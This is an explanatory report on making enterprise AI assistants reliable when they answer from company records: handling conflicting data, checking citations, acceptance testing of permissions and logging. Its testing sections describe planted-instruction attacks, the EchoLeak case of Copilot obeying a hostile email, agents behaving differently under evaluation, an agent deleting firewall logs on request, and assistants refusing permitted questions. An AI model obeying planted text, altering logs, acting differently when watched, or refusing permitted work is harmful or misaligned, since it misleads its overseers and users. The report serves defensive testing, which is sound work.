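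Evidence that written rules help is fairly strong. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, asked three models 100 questions about a retail database. With only a description of the tables, the models got 46% to 51% right. The researchers then added a document of a page or two (4 kilobytes), which included guidance on which table to use for each kind of question and how the company calculates its measures. Accuracy rose to 68% or 69% for all three models, though almost a third of the answers were still wrong. Duan (2026), in *UniDataAgent*, reports 95.0% accuracy on real business questions when an assistant used a structured record of a company's definitions, compared with 72.5% when it searched documents. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells software for maintaining such definitions.

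Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest keeping a written store of the facts that employees learn in their first weeks, such as the date the roadmap moved to a new project. They haven't yet measured how much it would help, but one result suggests that a capable model would use it. When Salesforce and HubSpot listed different amounts for the same deal, and a HubSpot field identified Salesforce as the system of record, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the right answer in all six runs. The other ten agents gave it once in 30 runs, so putting the rule in the assistant's instructions is probably safer than leaving it in a field for the model to find.

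A system of record can still be wrong, as when Salesforce, the natural place to look up Dovewood's credit, showed 0%. The assistant should use the system of record for its answer and mention any serious conflict. For the laptop with three records, it could write: "The laptop's status is unknown. When it last reported, 19 days ago, it didn't have the update. A technician commented on Monday that it was updated by hand."

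### Showing dates and when a value stops being valid

Every value in the answer should appear with the date when the source system last confirmed it. If a laptop last reported to the device-management system before the update was released, the system has no record of whether the update is installed. If this is true of 12 of the 87 laptops, the assistant should report that 75 lack the update and that the status of the other 12 is unknown, because the analyst may need to find those 12 before doing anything else.

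Dates are less useful for documents such as policies. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with two different question dates, one when its advice still applied and one after it had stopped applying. Changing the question date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also gave the date the advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

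A company should therefore mark an old patching policy "replaced by version 4 on June 30" instead of relying on its date. A file's last-modified date is especially misleading, since correcting a typo in the old policy can make it look newer than its replacement. In the same study, ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top.

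Yavin and colleagues built a fuller version of this. Their system breaks policies, audit reports, tickets and chat messages into single statements, and stores each with its source, author, date and period of validity. If two sources contradict each other, it keeps both statements and returns the conflict with the search results. It also gives each statement an authority score, taken from its best source:

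**authority = the highest value of (weight of the source type × rating of the particular source)**

Suppose a signed policy has a weight of 1 and a rating of 0.9, and a chat message repeating the rule has a weight of 0.3 and a rating of 0.5. The statement's authority is 0.9. An average would reduce it to about 0.5, so repeating a policy in chat would make the policy seem less reliable.

An agent using this system alongside live data pointed out the conflict in 97% of tasks in which an old audit finding was no longer true. The researchers work for Sola Security and ran the test on one organization's systems. The system missed a fifth of the relevant statements when it read the documents, and it can't report conflicts with statements it didn't store.

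### Looking for contrary evidence

*DoGBench* cites research finding that models tend to look for evidence that supports their first idea. The assistant's instructions can counteract this by requiring a second search for evidence against its answer. Before reporting that a laptop has no open ticket, the assistant would search the other queues, the previous owner's tickets and any merged or moved tickets. Before relying on a policy, it would search for a later version.

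Ordinary code can do much of this. A script that already joins the four systems can compare the device-management status with the ticket comments for all 87 laptops and list the laptops where they disagree. The model then has to explain perhaps five conflicts, and can't overlook them as the agent did in the question about software versions.

Written rules for handling conflicts seem to help as well. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that people had asked a company's assistants, giving the models documents that contradicted each other. The best model noticed the contradiction in only 44% of cases. All 13 did better on questions whose instructions explained how to handle a conflict, for example by citing both reports. The researchers didn't assign those instructions at random, so the questions that had them may also have been easier. The models are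 also older than the current ones.

Giving the model more time to reason helps less reliably. In *SlackBench*, raising reasoning effort from low to high improved Claude Opus 4.7's score on unanswerable and false-premise questions from 50% to 73%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 42% to 33%.

### Reporting that nothing turned up

Refusing to answer when information is missing is harder for models than reporting a conflict, because there is no contradiction to point to. In Miao and colleagues' test, the best model declined only 43% of the questions that its documents couldn't answer. Instructions about missing information made a clear difference for just two of the 13 models. Retrieving more records can make the problem worse. In Lee and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized 87% of the unanswerable questions with 10 retrieved records but only 75% with 50, perhaps because a larger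 set is more likely to contain something that resembles an answer.

Some agents also give up too easily. In *SlackBench*, one agent had to identify a colleague who was reluctant to take on work. It searched for words like "reluctant", found none and declined to answer, although the messages showed someone turning down tasks and missing deadlines. An assistant that searches for "security update" may likewise miss a ticket that says "Windows keeps restarting".

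A search usually can't support the claim "This laptop has no ticket." A better answer would be "I found no open ticket for this laptop. I searched the IT support queue by serial number, network name and the user's email address. I did not search the security queue." The analyst can then see what wasn't searched and check it in a minute. The assistant's program should write the list of searches from its own log, leaving out any system or queue that the user isn't supposed to know about.

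## Checking an answer against its cited sources

Assistants cite sources so that readers can check their answers, but checking the citations catches only some mistakes. An analyst may open a cited ticket and find exactly what the answer reports, but the answer is still wrong if the ticket is about a different laptop from the one in the question.

### How assistants make citations

The model usually writes the citations together with the answer. The program numbers the retrieved records and instructs the model to put the right number after each sentence. The model generates that number like any other word, so it can pick the wrong one. If it has to write out a web address, it can invent one. This method does not by itself guarantee that the citations are correct, although the program can check that each one leads to a record it retrieved.

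Some programs add citations after the model has finished its answer. They search for a passage similar to each sentence and attach a link to it. The source certainly exists, and it supports the sentence if the matching works well, but the model may never have received it as input. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design because they don't reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

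Software can also tie each citation to an exact passage. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a feature from Anthropic that gives the exact character position of the cited text. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Bloomberg after a one-month pilot with 55 employees and about 4,000 questions. The pilot assistant had cited pages that didn't exist, real documents that didn't contain the claim, and long documents in which people struggled to find the relevant text.

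In the new system, a model first copies out passages that might answer the question, each with the address of its document. Ordinary code then measures how much of the passage really occurs in that document:

**overlap = five-word sequences found in both ÷ all five-word sequences in the passage**

The code keeps any passage with an overlap above 0.7. If the overlap is lower, it keeps only the matching part. If nothing matches, it searches the other retrieved documents for the passage and corrects the address if it finds a match. Otherwise, it drops the passage. A second model call writes the answer from what remains. When the user clicks a citation, the document opens at the highlighted passage.

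Kabra and colleagues tested this on about 500 questions from the pilot, using two Llama models. When the prompt simply asked for citations, 31% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger model's cited at least one page that the search had not returned. Asking for a citation after every sentence raised these shares to 54% and 23%. With the new system, both fell to zero. The share of the larger model's answers that cited at least one document chosen by an expert rose from 73% to 93%. The average response time rose from about 10 seconds to 12.

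The overlap check doesn't guarantee that a passage matches its source exactly. A 30-word passage contains 26 five-word sequences, and changing one word affects at most five of them. The overlap would still be at least 21/26, or 81%, so the code would keep the altered passage. The changed word could be a serial number or a date, so it makes sense to require an exact match for those. A model writes the final sentence, which may also include claims that aren't in the passage. Kabra and colleagues designed the system for answers that stay close to the source's wording and don't recommend it for summaries that combine or heavily rephrase documents.

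### Five questions about a citation

| Question | How to find out | How the laptop answer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist and open? | Click the link | The ticket number is invented |
| Does it support the sentence? | Compare the sentence with the passage | One ticket reports a full disk, but the sentence blames full disks for most failures |
| Did the model rely on it? | Change the source in a test copy and ask again | The model already knew the claim and found a document that agrees |
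| Is it current and authoritative? | Check its date and whether it is the system of record | A newer version has replaced the cited policy |
| Did the assistant leave out anything relevant? | Look at what it searched | A ticket is in a queue that it didn't search |

A reader can answer the first two questions by following a link to the exact supporting passage. If the link also shows the source's date and type, it helps with the fourth. The link isn't evidence that the model relied on the passage, and it can't show what the assistant missed, because it leads only to what the assistant found. An answer such as "This laptop has no open ticket" has no passage to cite.

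A model that rarely cites unsuitable sources may still often misrepresent the ones it cites. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 761,495 citations from ten models with web search. About 31% misrepresented the source, and 27% came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30% and 12%. In a company, an assistant might choose an unsuitable source by accurately quoting a chat message when it should have used the signed policy.

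### How often the source supports the sentence

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang published an early audit of generative search engines, which answer questions in prose with links to web pages. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) cites the audit as evidence that fluent answers often have citations that don't support them.

More recent audits found the same problem in newer systems. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research assistants. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research questions. Seo and colleagues used 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers 4,649 citations that three models with downloadable weights made to real biomedical papers. Language models did most of the judging in these audits.

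| Audit | Citations that supported the claim |
|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 31% (GPT-5 with web search) to 79% (GPT-5 deep research) |
| Onweller and colleagues | 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) among leading models |
| Seo and colleagues | 55% to 88%, depending on the model, counting partial support |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 37% fully and another 47% partly |

In Onweller and colleagues' audit, at least 94% of the leading models' links opened, and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. A reader who checks only that a link opens and the page title looks relevant will therefore miss most of the bad citations.

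The exact percentages depend heavily on the method. Onweller and colleagues counted a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, so a model that meant it only for the last sentence would lose points. The judges also make mistakes. Some of the same researchers later tested eight models as judges. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, found that these judges wrongly rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims. Suppose 75% of a system's citations are good, and the judge rejects 30% of the good ones and accepts 5% of the bad ones. The audit will then report a support rate of

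**0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 54%**

The real rates could therefore be well above those in the table. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from another evaluation method that range from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The audits in the table also don't include the strongest current models, which probably do better. Even so, a working link to a relevant page seems to be weak evidence that a sentence is true.

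Onweller and colleagues found that citations became less reliable when they let two models make more tool calls. With 2 calls, about 79% of GPT-5.4's citations supported their claims, but this fell to 46% with 10 calls and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still opened and the pages were relevant, so the models apparently mixed up information from different sources. An assistant that reads dozens of tickets one by one could have the same problem.

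Better instructions can improve an assistant's citations a little. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) reports that adding guidance on citations to a research agent called AI-Q raised its citation recall, the share of the answer with supporting citations, from 64.5% to 69.6%. Precision, the share of citations that were appropriate, rose from 87.6% to 91.0%.

All the audits in the table cover public sources, mostly web pages, and Onweller and colleagues exclude company systems from their conclusions. An internal document store has fewer promotional pages than the web, but it may have hundreds of tickets that look alike. The Bloomberg study is closer to the laptop question, but its 93% is the share of answers that cited at least one suitable document, which is much easier to achieve than supporting every sentence.

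### Whether the model relied on the source

Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped cause the model to write it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training, then look for a document that agrees and cite it. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader can't tell this from the text.

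To test for this, the researchers asked Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, questions from a public dataset. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents without any context, and asked the questions again. When an answer repeated the original phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random and 57% of the time if it was relevant but had not been cited before. The paper's summary gives the second figure as "up to 57%" of citations, but it comes from planted text and doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

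van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined what happens inside a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, when it adds a citation to a short factual answer. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. Strengthening the parts of the model involved restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. This suggests that the model's decision to cite is partly separate from how it finds the answer. Larger models may work differently, but name matching would be a poor guide in a ticketing system where two people are called Maria Garcia.

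For most of the laptop answer, whether the cited record supports a sentence matters more than whether the model took the sentence from that record. The model can't have learned in training which of the company's laptops lack this month's update, and if the cited record confirms the sentence, the analyst can usually act on it. General statements are riskier. If the answer says that the update needs a restart, the model may have known this already and cited a company guide that only mentions restarts.

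Faithfulness matters more when someone uses the citations to find out what influenced an answer, for example after a security incident. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot followed instructions in a hostile email and didn't cite it. The program's log of everything the model read is better evidence than the citations. A developer can also check faithfulness by changing the relevant fact in a test copy of the source. If the copy of the patching policy now allows 10 days, but the model still answers "14 days" and cites that copy, the citation is unfaithful.

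### How people use citations

People seldom open the sources that an assistant cites. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine public chatbots. On every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked fewer than 25% of the citations. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for a chatbot with poor references. A study of 12 students can't show whether employees would check more often because their work depends on the answer, or less often because they are busy.

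Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. Some of the citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though this may be partly because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

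Showing the exact supporting text seems to make an answer easier to check. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) compared three displays in a study of eight people, using answers about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents. Participants rated text chosen to explain the answer 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness in judging whether the answer was correct. When they saw no supporting text, or text from an ordinary similarity search, they often went back to searching the document for keywords. One participant complained that the similarity results looked like search results and didn't explain the answer.

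The Bloomberg system also highlights the exact passage. More than 200 employees used it over five months, and the rate of favorable ratings was 28% higher than for the earlier assistant, though other changes could have contributed to the increase. *PaperTrail* (2026) introduces a more detailed display for questions about research papers, which divides an answer into separate claims and shows the matching evidence for each. That would suit a sentence with several facts, such as a laptop's user, status and ticket number. Favorable ratings don't prove that people catch more mistakes, so a company choosing a display should plant some errors and count how many its own staff find.

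### What a count needs instead of a passage

The count of 87 comes from a query, so there is no passage to cite for it. The analyst needs to know which systems the assistant queried, what it filtered out, when the query ran and, for a joined list, which field it used to match records and how many records had no match. Without these details, the analyst might click a link to the device-management system, see a list of laptops and assume that it confirms the count.

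To explain a query to ordinary users, Ahmed suggests a "query card" in plain language. For the laptop question, one might look like this:

| Item | Query card |
|---|---|
| Question as understood | Which laptops in use lack this month's update, and does each have any open ticket? |
| Systems queried | Device management, asset inventory, staff directory, ticketing system |
| Filters | Excludes spare laptops; includes only tickets in the IT support queue |
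| Time | Query ran today at 9:40; the oldest laptop report is two days old |
| Match field | 22 laptops matched a ticket by serial number, 6 by network name and 3 by the user's name |
| Unmatched records | 56 laptops have no matching ticket |
| Not searched | Security queue |

The analyst can check the arithmetic immediately: 22 + 6 + 3 = 31 laptops with a ticket, and 31 + 56 = 87. More importantly, the last row shows that 56 is only the number of laptops without a ticket in the IT support queue.

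The query card is an untested proposal, and Ahmed says both its usefulness and the risk of disclosing information need study. A line such as "excludes three directors' laptops" could reveal something the access rules were meant to hide. As with citations, users may also trust an answer more because it has a card, even if they haven't read the card. The program should fill in the card from its own log, as with the list of searches.

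### What a second model can check

A second model can read each sentence with its cited source and flag any that the source doesn't support. Leung and colleagues tested this on one long report that covered 25 topics and contained 624 pairs of claims and citations. They had deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of the claims. One altered sentence described a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited textbook described an infinite one.

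The eight judges caught between about 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of error. The hardest to catch were partly true claims, understatements and credit given to the wrong person. False alarms were a larger problem because the judges rejected 18% to 47% of good citations, which would mean three to eight false alarms in an answer with 18 good citations. A second model can therefore help the analyst decide which sentences to read first, but its flag alone isn't enough reason to delete a sentence.

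The most expensive judge model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but differences in how well the models judged whether a source supported a claim were too small to distinguish from chance. On the hardest cases, the models that had helped to label the data agreed with the human reviewer about support only 43% to 67% of the time.

Current models can also catch many mistakes when they check claims in a separate step. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether models could tell if earlier papers had already studied a research question. In one set of answers, separate checks by leading models rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims. However, this result measures agreement between models, and two models can share the same misunderstanding.

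A second model that is given only a sentence and its cited source can't find a ticket that the assistant never retrieved. It may also approve a wrong match. A ticket that mentions the network name LT-0417 appears to support a sentence about LT-0417, even if the company has since given that name to another laptop. The second model could detect this error only if it were also given the inventory record. It can't determine from the text whether the assistant relied on the source. It needs the same permission limits and protection from hostile text as the assistant.

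### Sources that the reader can't open

Suppose the analyst forwards the answer to a manager who has no access to the ticketing system. The manager can't check the sentences about tickets, and the answer may disclose information the manager isn't allowed to see. It would be better for the manager to ask the assistant the same question, so that it applies the manager's permissions. If the new answer leaves out too much, the analyst can ask the owner of the tickets what the manager may see.

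An analyst should be able to open every source cited in their own answer. If they can't, the link may be broken, or someone may have changed the permissions since the assistant read the record. The assistant may also have used a service account or an outdated index to read something the analyst was never entitled to see. The analyst should report the problem rather than ask a colleague for a copy.

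If the user can't open a source, the assistant shouldn't cite it, because even a title can reveal a secret. It should also leave out any claim that depends on that source. A reader who can't check a sentence should treat it as unconfirmed and avoid basing an important decision on it.

### A checking procedure

Checking every sentence of an answer can take longer than doing the work by hand, so it makes sense to start with the sentences that would change what the reader does next.

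1. Mark the sentences that the decision depends on.
2. Open the cited source for each one and find the passage. Compare names, numbers and dates, and look closely at words such as "most" and "because".
3. Check that the source is current and is the right authority for that fact.
4. For a count or a joined list, read the query card. Check that the numbers add up and that no relevant system or queue is missing.
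5. Open the records that the assistant matched without a strong identifier such as a serial number, and compare a second field.
6. Look for omissions by searching one more place and checking a random sample of the records that the answer describes as having no match.

| What the reader will do | Check |
|---|---|
| Email one laptop user | Steps 1 and 2 |
| Report the figures to a manager | Steps 1 to 5 |
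| Disconnect the laptops tonight | All six steps, and a colleague obtains the list separately |

Charts and slides need particular care in step 2. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 83% of questions that depended on one text record but only 28% of those that required several images.

Suppose the assistant gives the analyst this answer, along with the query card above:

1. This month's security update is missing from 87 laptops (device-management query).
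2. Of these, 31 have an open ticket (joined list).
3. The other 56 have no open ticket (joined list).
4. Maria Garcia's laptop, LT-0417, has had a ticket open since March (ticket 2291).
5. Most of the updates failed because the disk was full (ticket 2304).
6. Company policy allows 14 days to install a security update (patching policy, version 4).

Sentence 5 fails at step 2. Ticket 2304 describes one laptop with a full disk and contains nothing about the other 86, so it can't support the word "most". A second model would probably flag this sentence too.

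Sentence 4 passes step 2 because ticket 2291 is open, dates from March and mentions LT-0417. A second model would probably approve it too. The analyst finds the error in step 5. The assistant matched this ticket by network name, so the analyst compares a second field and finds that Garcia's laptop entered service in June. The ticket is about the previous laptop with that name, and nobody closed it when the company replaced the machine. An analyst who only planned to email Garcia might have stopped after step 2 and missed this, but the only harm would have been one confusing email.

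The omission is in sentence 3. In step 4, the query card shows that the assistant didn't search the security queue. The analyst searches it and finds open tickets for four of the 56 laptops. The analyst might also have caught the omission in step 6, but less reliably. Even if the analyst looked up ten of the 56 laptops in both queues, the chance of including at least one of the four would be only a little over half.

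The policy in sentence 6 passes steps 2 and 3 because version 4 is in force and contains the 14-day limit. The query card and the device-management list confirm the 87 in sentence 1. Sentence 2 also has to change because its total includes Garcia's wrong match and omits the four tickets in the security queue. The correct number of laptops with an open ticket is 31 − 1 + 4 = 34, which leaves 53 with no ticket in either queue. The analyst should delete the claim about full disks because the cause of most of the failures is still unknown.

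## Testing the assistant before release and watching it afterwards

The analyst who finds the wrong ticket beside Maria Garcia's name can correct that answer, but the fault that caused it will keep affecting other people's answers. A company can find many such faults with an acceptance test, a set of trials the assistant must pass before employees are allowed to use it. The test checks permissions first, because a leak is a reason to stop the release however good the answers are.

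In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies recommend testing agents in a sandbox and then releasing them in phases, with little access at first. They also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A list of laptops that lack a security update is probably sensitive, so a company that connects its device-management system to the assistant would be going further than these agencies recommend.

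### Testing permissions

The company creates test accounts for several roles, such as a security analyst, a help-desk technician, an HR officer, a contractor and a new employee who belongs to no groups. Each account should get its rights in the usual way, through the identity provider and the source systems. If a developer sets up the accounts by hand, the test may skip the step that is broken.

Testers then plant marker documents, each containing an invented name and fact that appear nowhere else, for example that the key to the Velmora cabinet is in room 614. If an answer mentions room 614, that detail almost certainly came from the marker document. Markers belong where access rules tend to fail, such as in a restricted queue, a ticket comment, an attachment, or a report that is open only to a group inside another group.

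Testers use each account to ask for each marker by name, and also to ask a vaguer question that might bring it up, such as where the company keeps its spare keys. They compare the results with a table of who may see what. They should count wrongful refusals as well as leaks, since an assistant that refused every request would pass a test that counted only leaks. They should also search everything the program passed to the model, because the model may have received a forbidden marker without including it in its answer.

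A cautious model can hide a broken access control. If the model declines to look up an HR ticket, testers don't learn whether the ticketing system would have refused the request. When Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph, they avoided this problem by replacing the model with a script that made the forbidden calls. A company can do the same with its own assistant.

Finally, testers withdraw access during the test and measure how long the old access lasts. Suppose they remove the contractor's account from a group at 10:00 and ask for a marker every five minutes. If the last successful answer comes at 10:35 and the first refusal at 10:40, the delay was between 35 and 40 minutes. The company should decide beforehand what delay it will accept.

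Testers should run separate trials for disabling an account, restricting one document and withdrawing the assistant's approval, because these changes may take effect by different routes. If an index updates on a schedule, they should also run the trials at different times of day, since a change made just before an update will seem to take effect at once. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about programs that check permissions only at startup and then rely on a stale "allow" decision. To catch this, testers should withdraw access mid-conversation in at least one trial, then ask a follow-up question that requires a new lookup.

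### Testing answers

Test questions should come from real requests, such as past help-desk tickets and searches, with personal details removed. A random sample of these shows how the assistant will do on ordinary work. The sample will probably contain few difficult cases, so testers add some on purpose and score them separately. If the two sets are scored together, the overall score depends mostly on how many difficult questions the testers added, as it did in Ahmed's 21-question study.

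| Kind of question | Example | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Which laptops lack this month's update? | The correct list |
| Ambiguous name | Does Maria Garcia have an open ticket? | The assistant asks which Maria Garcia |
| Conflicting records | Has this laptop had the update? | The status from device management, with a note that a technician's comment disagrees |
| No answer | Why did IT postpone the directors' update? | The assistant reports that it found no postponement |

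Two people should independently use the source systems to work out the answer to each test question, and settle any disagreement before the assistant sees the question. Ahmed points out that differently written queries can return the same result, so the test should compare results instead of the text of the queries. That requires a test database with fixed, known contents, because the answer key will be wrong once the data changes. The permission tests still have to use the live connectors, because a frozen copy wouldn't show how quickly real permission changes take effect.

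It's also worth asking each question several times and in different words. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that models are sensitive to small changes in wording and that consistent success over repeated trials often matters most. Suppose two assistants each score 90% on a test of 100 questions. One always gets the same 90 questions right. The other has a 90% chance of getting any question right each time it is asked, so it answers a given question correctly five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The first assistant is much easier to manage, because the company can tell employees which questions to avoid.

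Developers should not see all of the test questions. If they adjust the assistant until it does well on questions they have seen, the score no longer indicates how well it will answer new ones.

### Testing planted instructions

This part of the testing needs an environment with invented data and no connection to the internet or to real systems. Testers put instructions into tickets, emails and shared documents. The instructions can be harmless, such as asking the assistant to add a code word to its answer, look up an unrelated test record, or send a marker to a server inside the environment.

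For each trial, testers record whether the text reached the model, whether the model tried to follow it, and whether other software blocked the attempt. Suppose that in 100 trials the text reached the model 60 times, the model tried to follow it 9 times, and the software blocked 8 of those attempts. Only one attempt succeeded, but the 40 trials in which the text never reached the model tested almost nothing, and the software failed to block one of the nine attempts it faced. Testers can test the software on far more than nine attempts by running the blocked actions from a script, as in the permission tests.

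The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behavior during an evaluation. Testing with realistic tickets and ordinary questions makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

### Scoring each stage

Ahmed proposes scoring the stages of an answer separately. The measures in this table are Ahmed's, and the failures come from the laptop question.

| Stage | Output to record | Measure | Possible failure |
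|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The task and the kinds of data it needs | Accuracy and coverage | The assistant counts spare laptops in a cupboard |
| Entity binding | The exact person or device | Share identified correctly, and how often the assistant declines to choose | It picks the wrong Maria Garcia |
| Policy check | The data this user may see | Compliance and leakage rate | It reads a lawyer's tickets for the analyst |
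| Source planning | The tables and the links between them | F1 for the set chosen, and whether the query runs | It leaves out the security queue |
| Final answer | The result and its explanation | Correct result, and an explanation that matches it | It writes 78 when the query returned 87 |

A company can't work out what to fix from one overall score. If two assistants each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, one may have failed 20 times because it searched for asset tags in a system that uses serial numbers, which a better identifier map would fix. The other may have refused 20 permitted questions because its policy check was too strict. Small faults also add up. If each of the five stages works 97% of the time, independently of the others, all five work only 0.97⁵, or about 86%, of the time, even though no single stage has a large fault.

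An overall score may hide a serious failure. If the assistant reads the lawyers' tickets without permission but reports the right total, the answer counts as correct even though the policy check failed. Errors can also cancel out. An assistant that misses two laptops and counts two others twice still reports the correct total of 87.

A mistake at one stage usually causes mistakes in later stages. Suppose the assistant identifies the right person or device in 80 of 100 questions and then chooses the right sources in 76 of those 80. Source planning was right 95% of the time when it had correct input, but scoring it on all 100 questions gives only 76%. Ahmed recommends controlled tests in which the earlier stages are known to be right. For the other 20 questions, testers can supply the correct person or device and run source planning again.

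### What the numbers can support

With 10 test accounts and 40 markers, there are 400 combinations. Suppose 300 of them are forbidden and the assistant leaks none. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in 300 independent tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.0%**

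Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this bound, so the company would need about 3,000 clean tests to bring it down to 0.1%.

The 1% applies to requests that involve forbidden material. If a help desk asks 200 questions a day and 2% of them do, a 1% leak rate would mean about one leak every 25 working days.

The tests also have to be independent, and 300 combinations of the same accounts and markers may not be. If all the markers in one queue depend on a single access rule, the tests for those markers tend to pass or fail together. If the 300 tests cover only 30 separate rules, the upper bound would be closer to 10%.

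For accuracy, suppose the assistant gets 90 of 100 randomly chosen questions right. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range for the true rate. With *p̂* as the observed share, *n* as the number of questions and *z* = 1.96, the range is

**[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) ≈ 83% to 94%**

A company that wants good evidence of at least 90% accuracy therefore needs the assistant to get 96 out of 100 answers right, because the bottom of the range would then reach 90%.

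Both calculations account only for chance in which questions were picked, and assume that real questions resemble those in the test. If HR questions make up 5% of real use and the test had none, the assistant could score 90% on the test and still get every HR question wrong. Its real accuracy would then be 0.95 × 90%, or about 86%, and the test results would not show the problem. Likewise, 300 tests without a failure are no evidence that the assistant handles attachments safely if none of those tests included an attachment.

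If 1% of the testers' attack wordings succeed, that rate is useful for comparing two versions of the assistant. It isn't the probability of a break-in, because attackers don't choose wordings at random, and someone who finds one that works will use it every time.

### The log an investigator needs

The assistant's program needs to keep a record of its answers that can be searched by ticket as well as by user. If an employee complains that colleagues know about a disciplinary case, an investigator has to find every answer that drew on the ticket for that case, and who received it.

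| Log entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| User, time and question | Who asked, and for what task |
| Assistant, model version and any helper agents | Which program acted |
| Identifier, permissions and expiry of the token, but never the token itself | Whose authority the program used, and its limits |
| Each record read, with its version and the time | What could have influenced the answer |
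| Each policy decision, including refusals | Why the program could or could not read a record |
| The answer and citations as shown | What the user learned |

Surapani and colleagues list similar questions about any tool call, including which chain of delegation led to it. The OpenID Foundation (2026) warns that the source system's log may not help much with that question if the assistant signs in with a person's credentials. An investigator can compare that log with the assistant's if both record the same request number.

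A complete log can still be useless. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports advice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that log data may arrive too late, lack key details or carry unreliable timestamps. A company can check for these problems during the acceptance test by asking someone who didn't run the trials to trace one leaked marker using only the log.

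The assistant must not be able to change its own log, so a separate program should write it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete log entries until a person has reviewed it. In its hypothetical example, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The logging program can include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. Someone has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere, or an intruder could alter an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it.

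The log is sensitive, perhaps more so than any one source system, because it can hold HR answers, lists of vulnerable laptops and an analyst's questions about a named colleague all in one place. Few people should have access to it, the company should record each time they open it, and no connector should copy it into the assistant's index. Storing a source record's number and version instead of its text reduces the exposure, but the company can recover the text later only if the source system keeps old versions. The log still has to include the assistant's full answer, because asking the model again may produce a different one. The company also needs a date for deleting old entries.

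Official standards for all this are unfinished, so for now a company has to write its own requirements. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project that would link each agent's actions to its identity and to the user who delegated authority to it. They ask the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof, and they leave retrieval-augmented generation, the usual method for answering from documents, out of scope. NIST followed the draft in October 2026 with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Its security controls for agents, part of *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, were still in development that month. (A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".)

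### When to test again

The results of an acceptance test apply to the assistant as it was when tested. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends evaluating agents when their tools, models or access to resources change.

| Change | What could go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | The assistant stops asking which Maria Garcia | Answers and planted instructions |
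| New or updated connector | It starts copying attachments that the old one skipped | All tests that involve that system |
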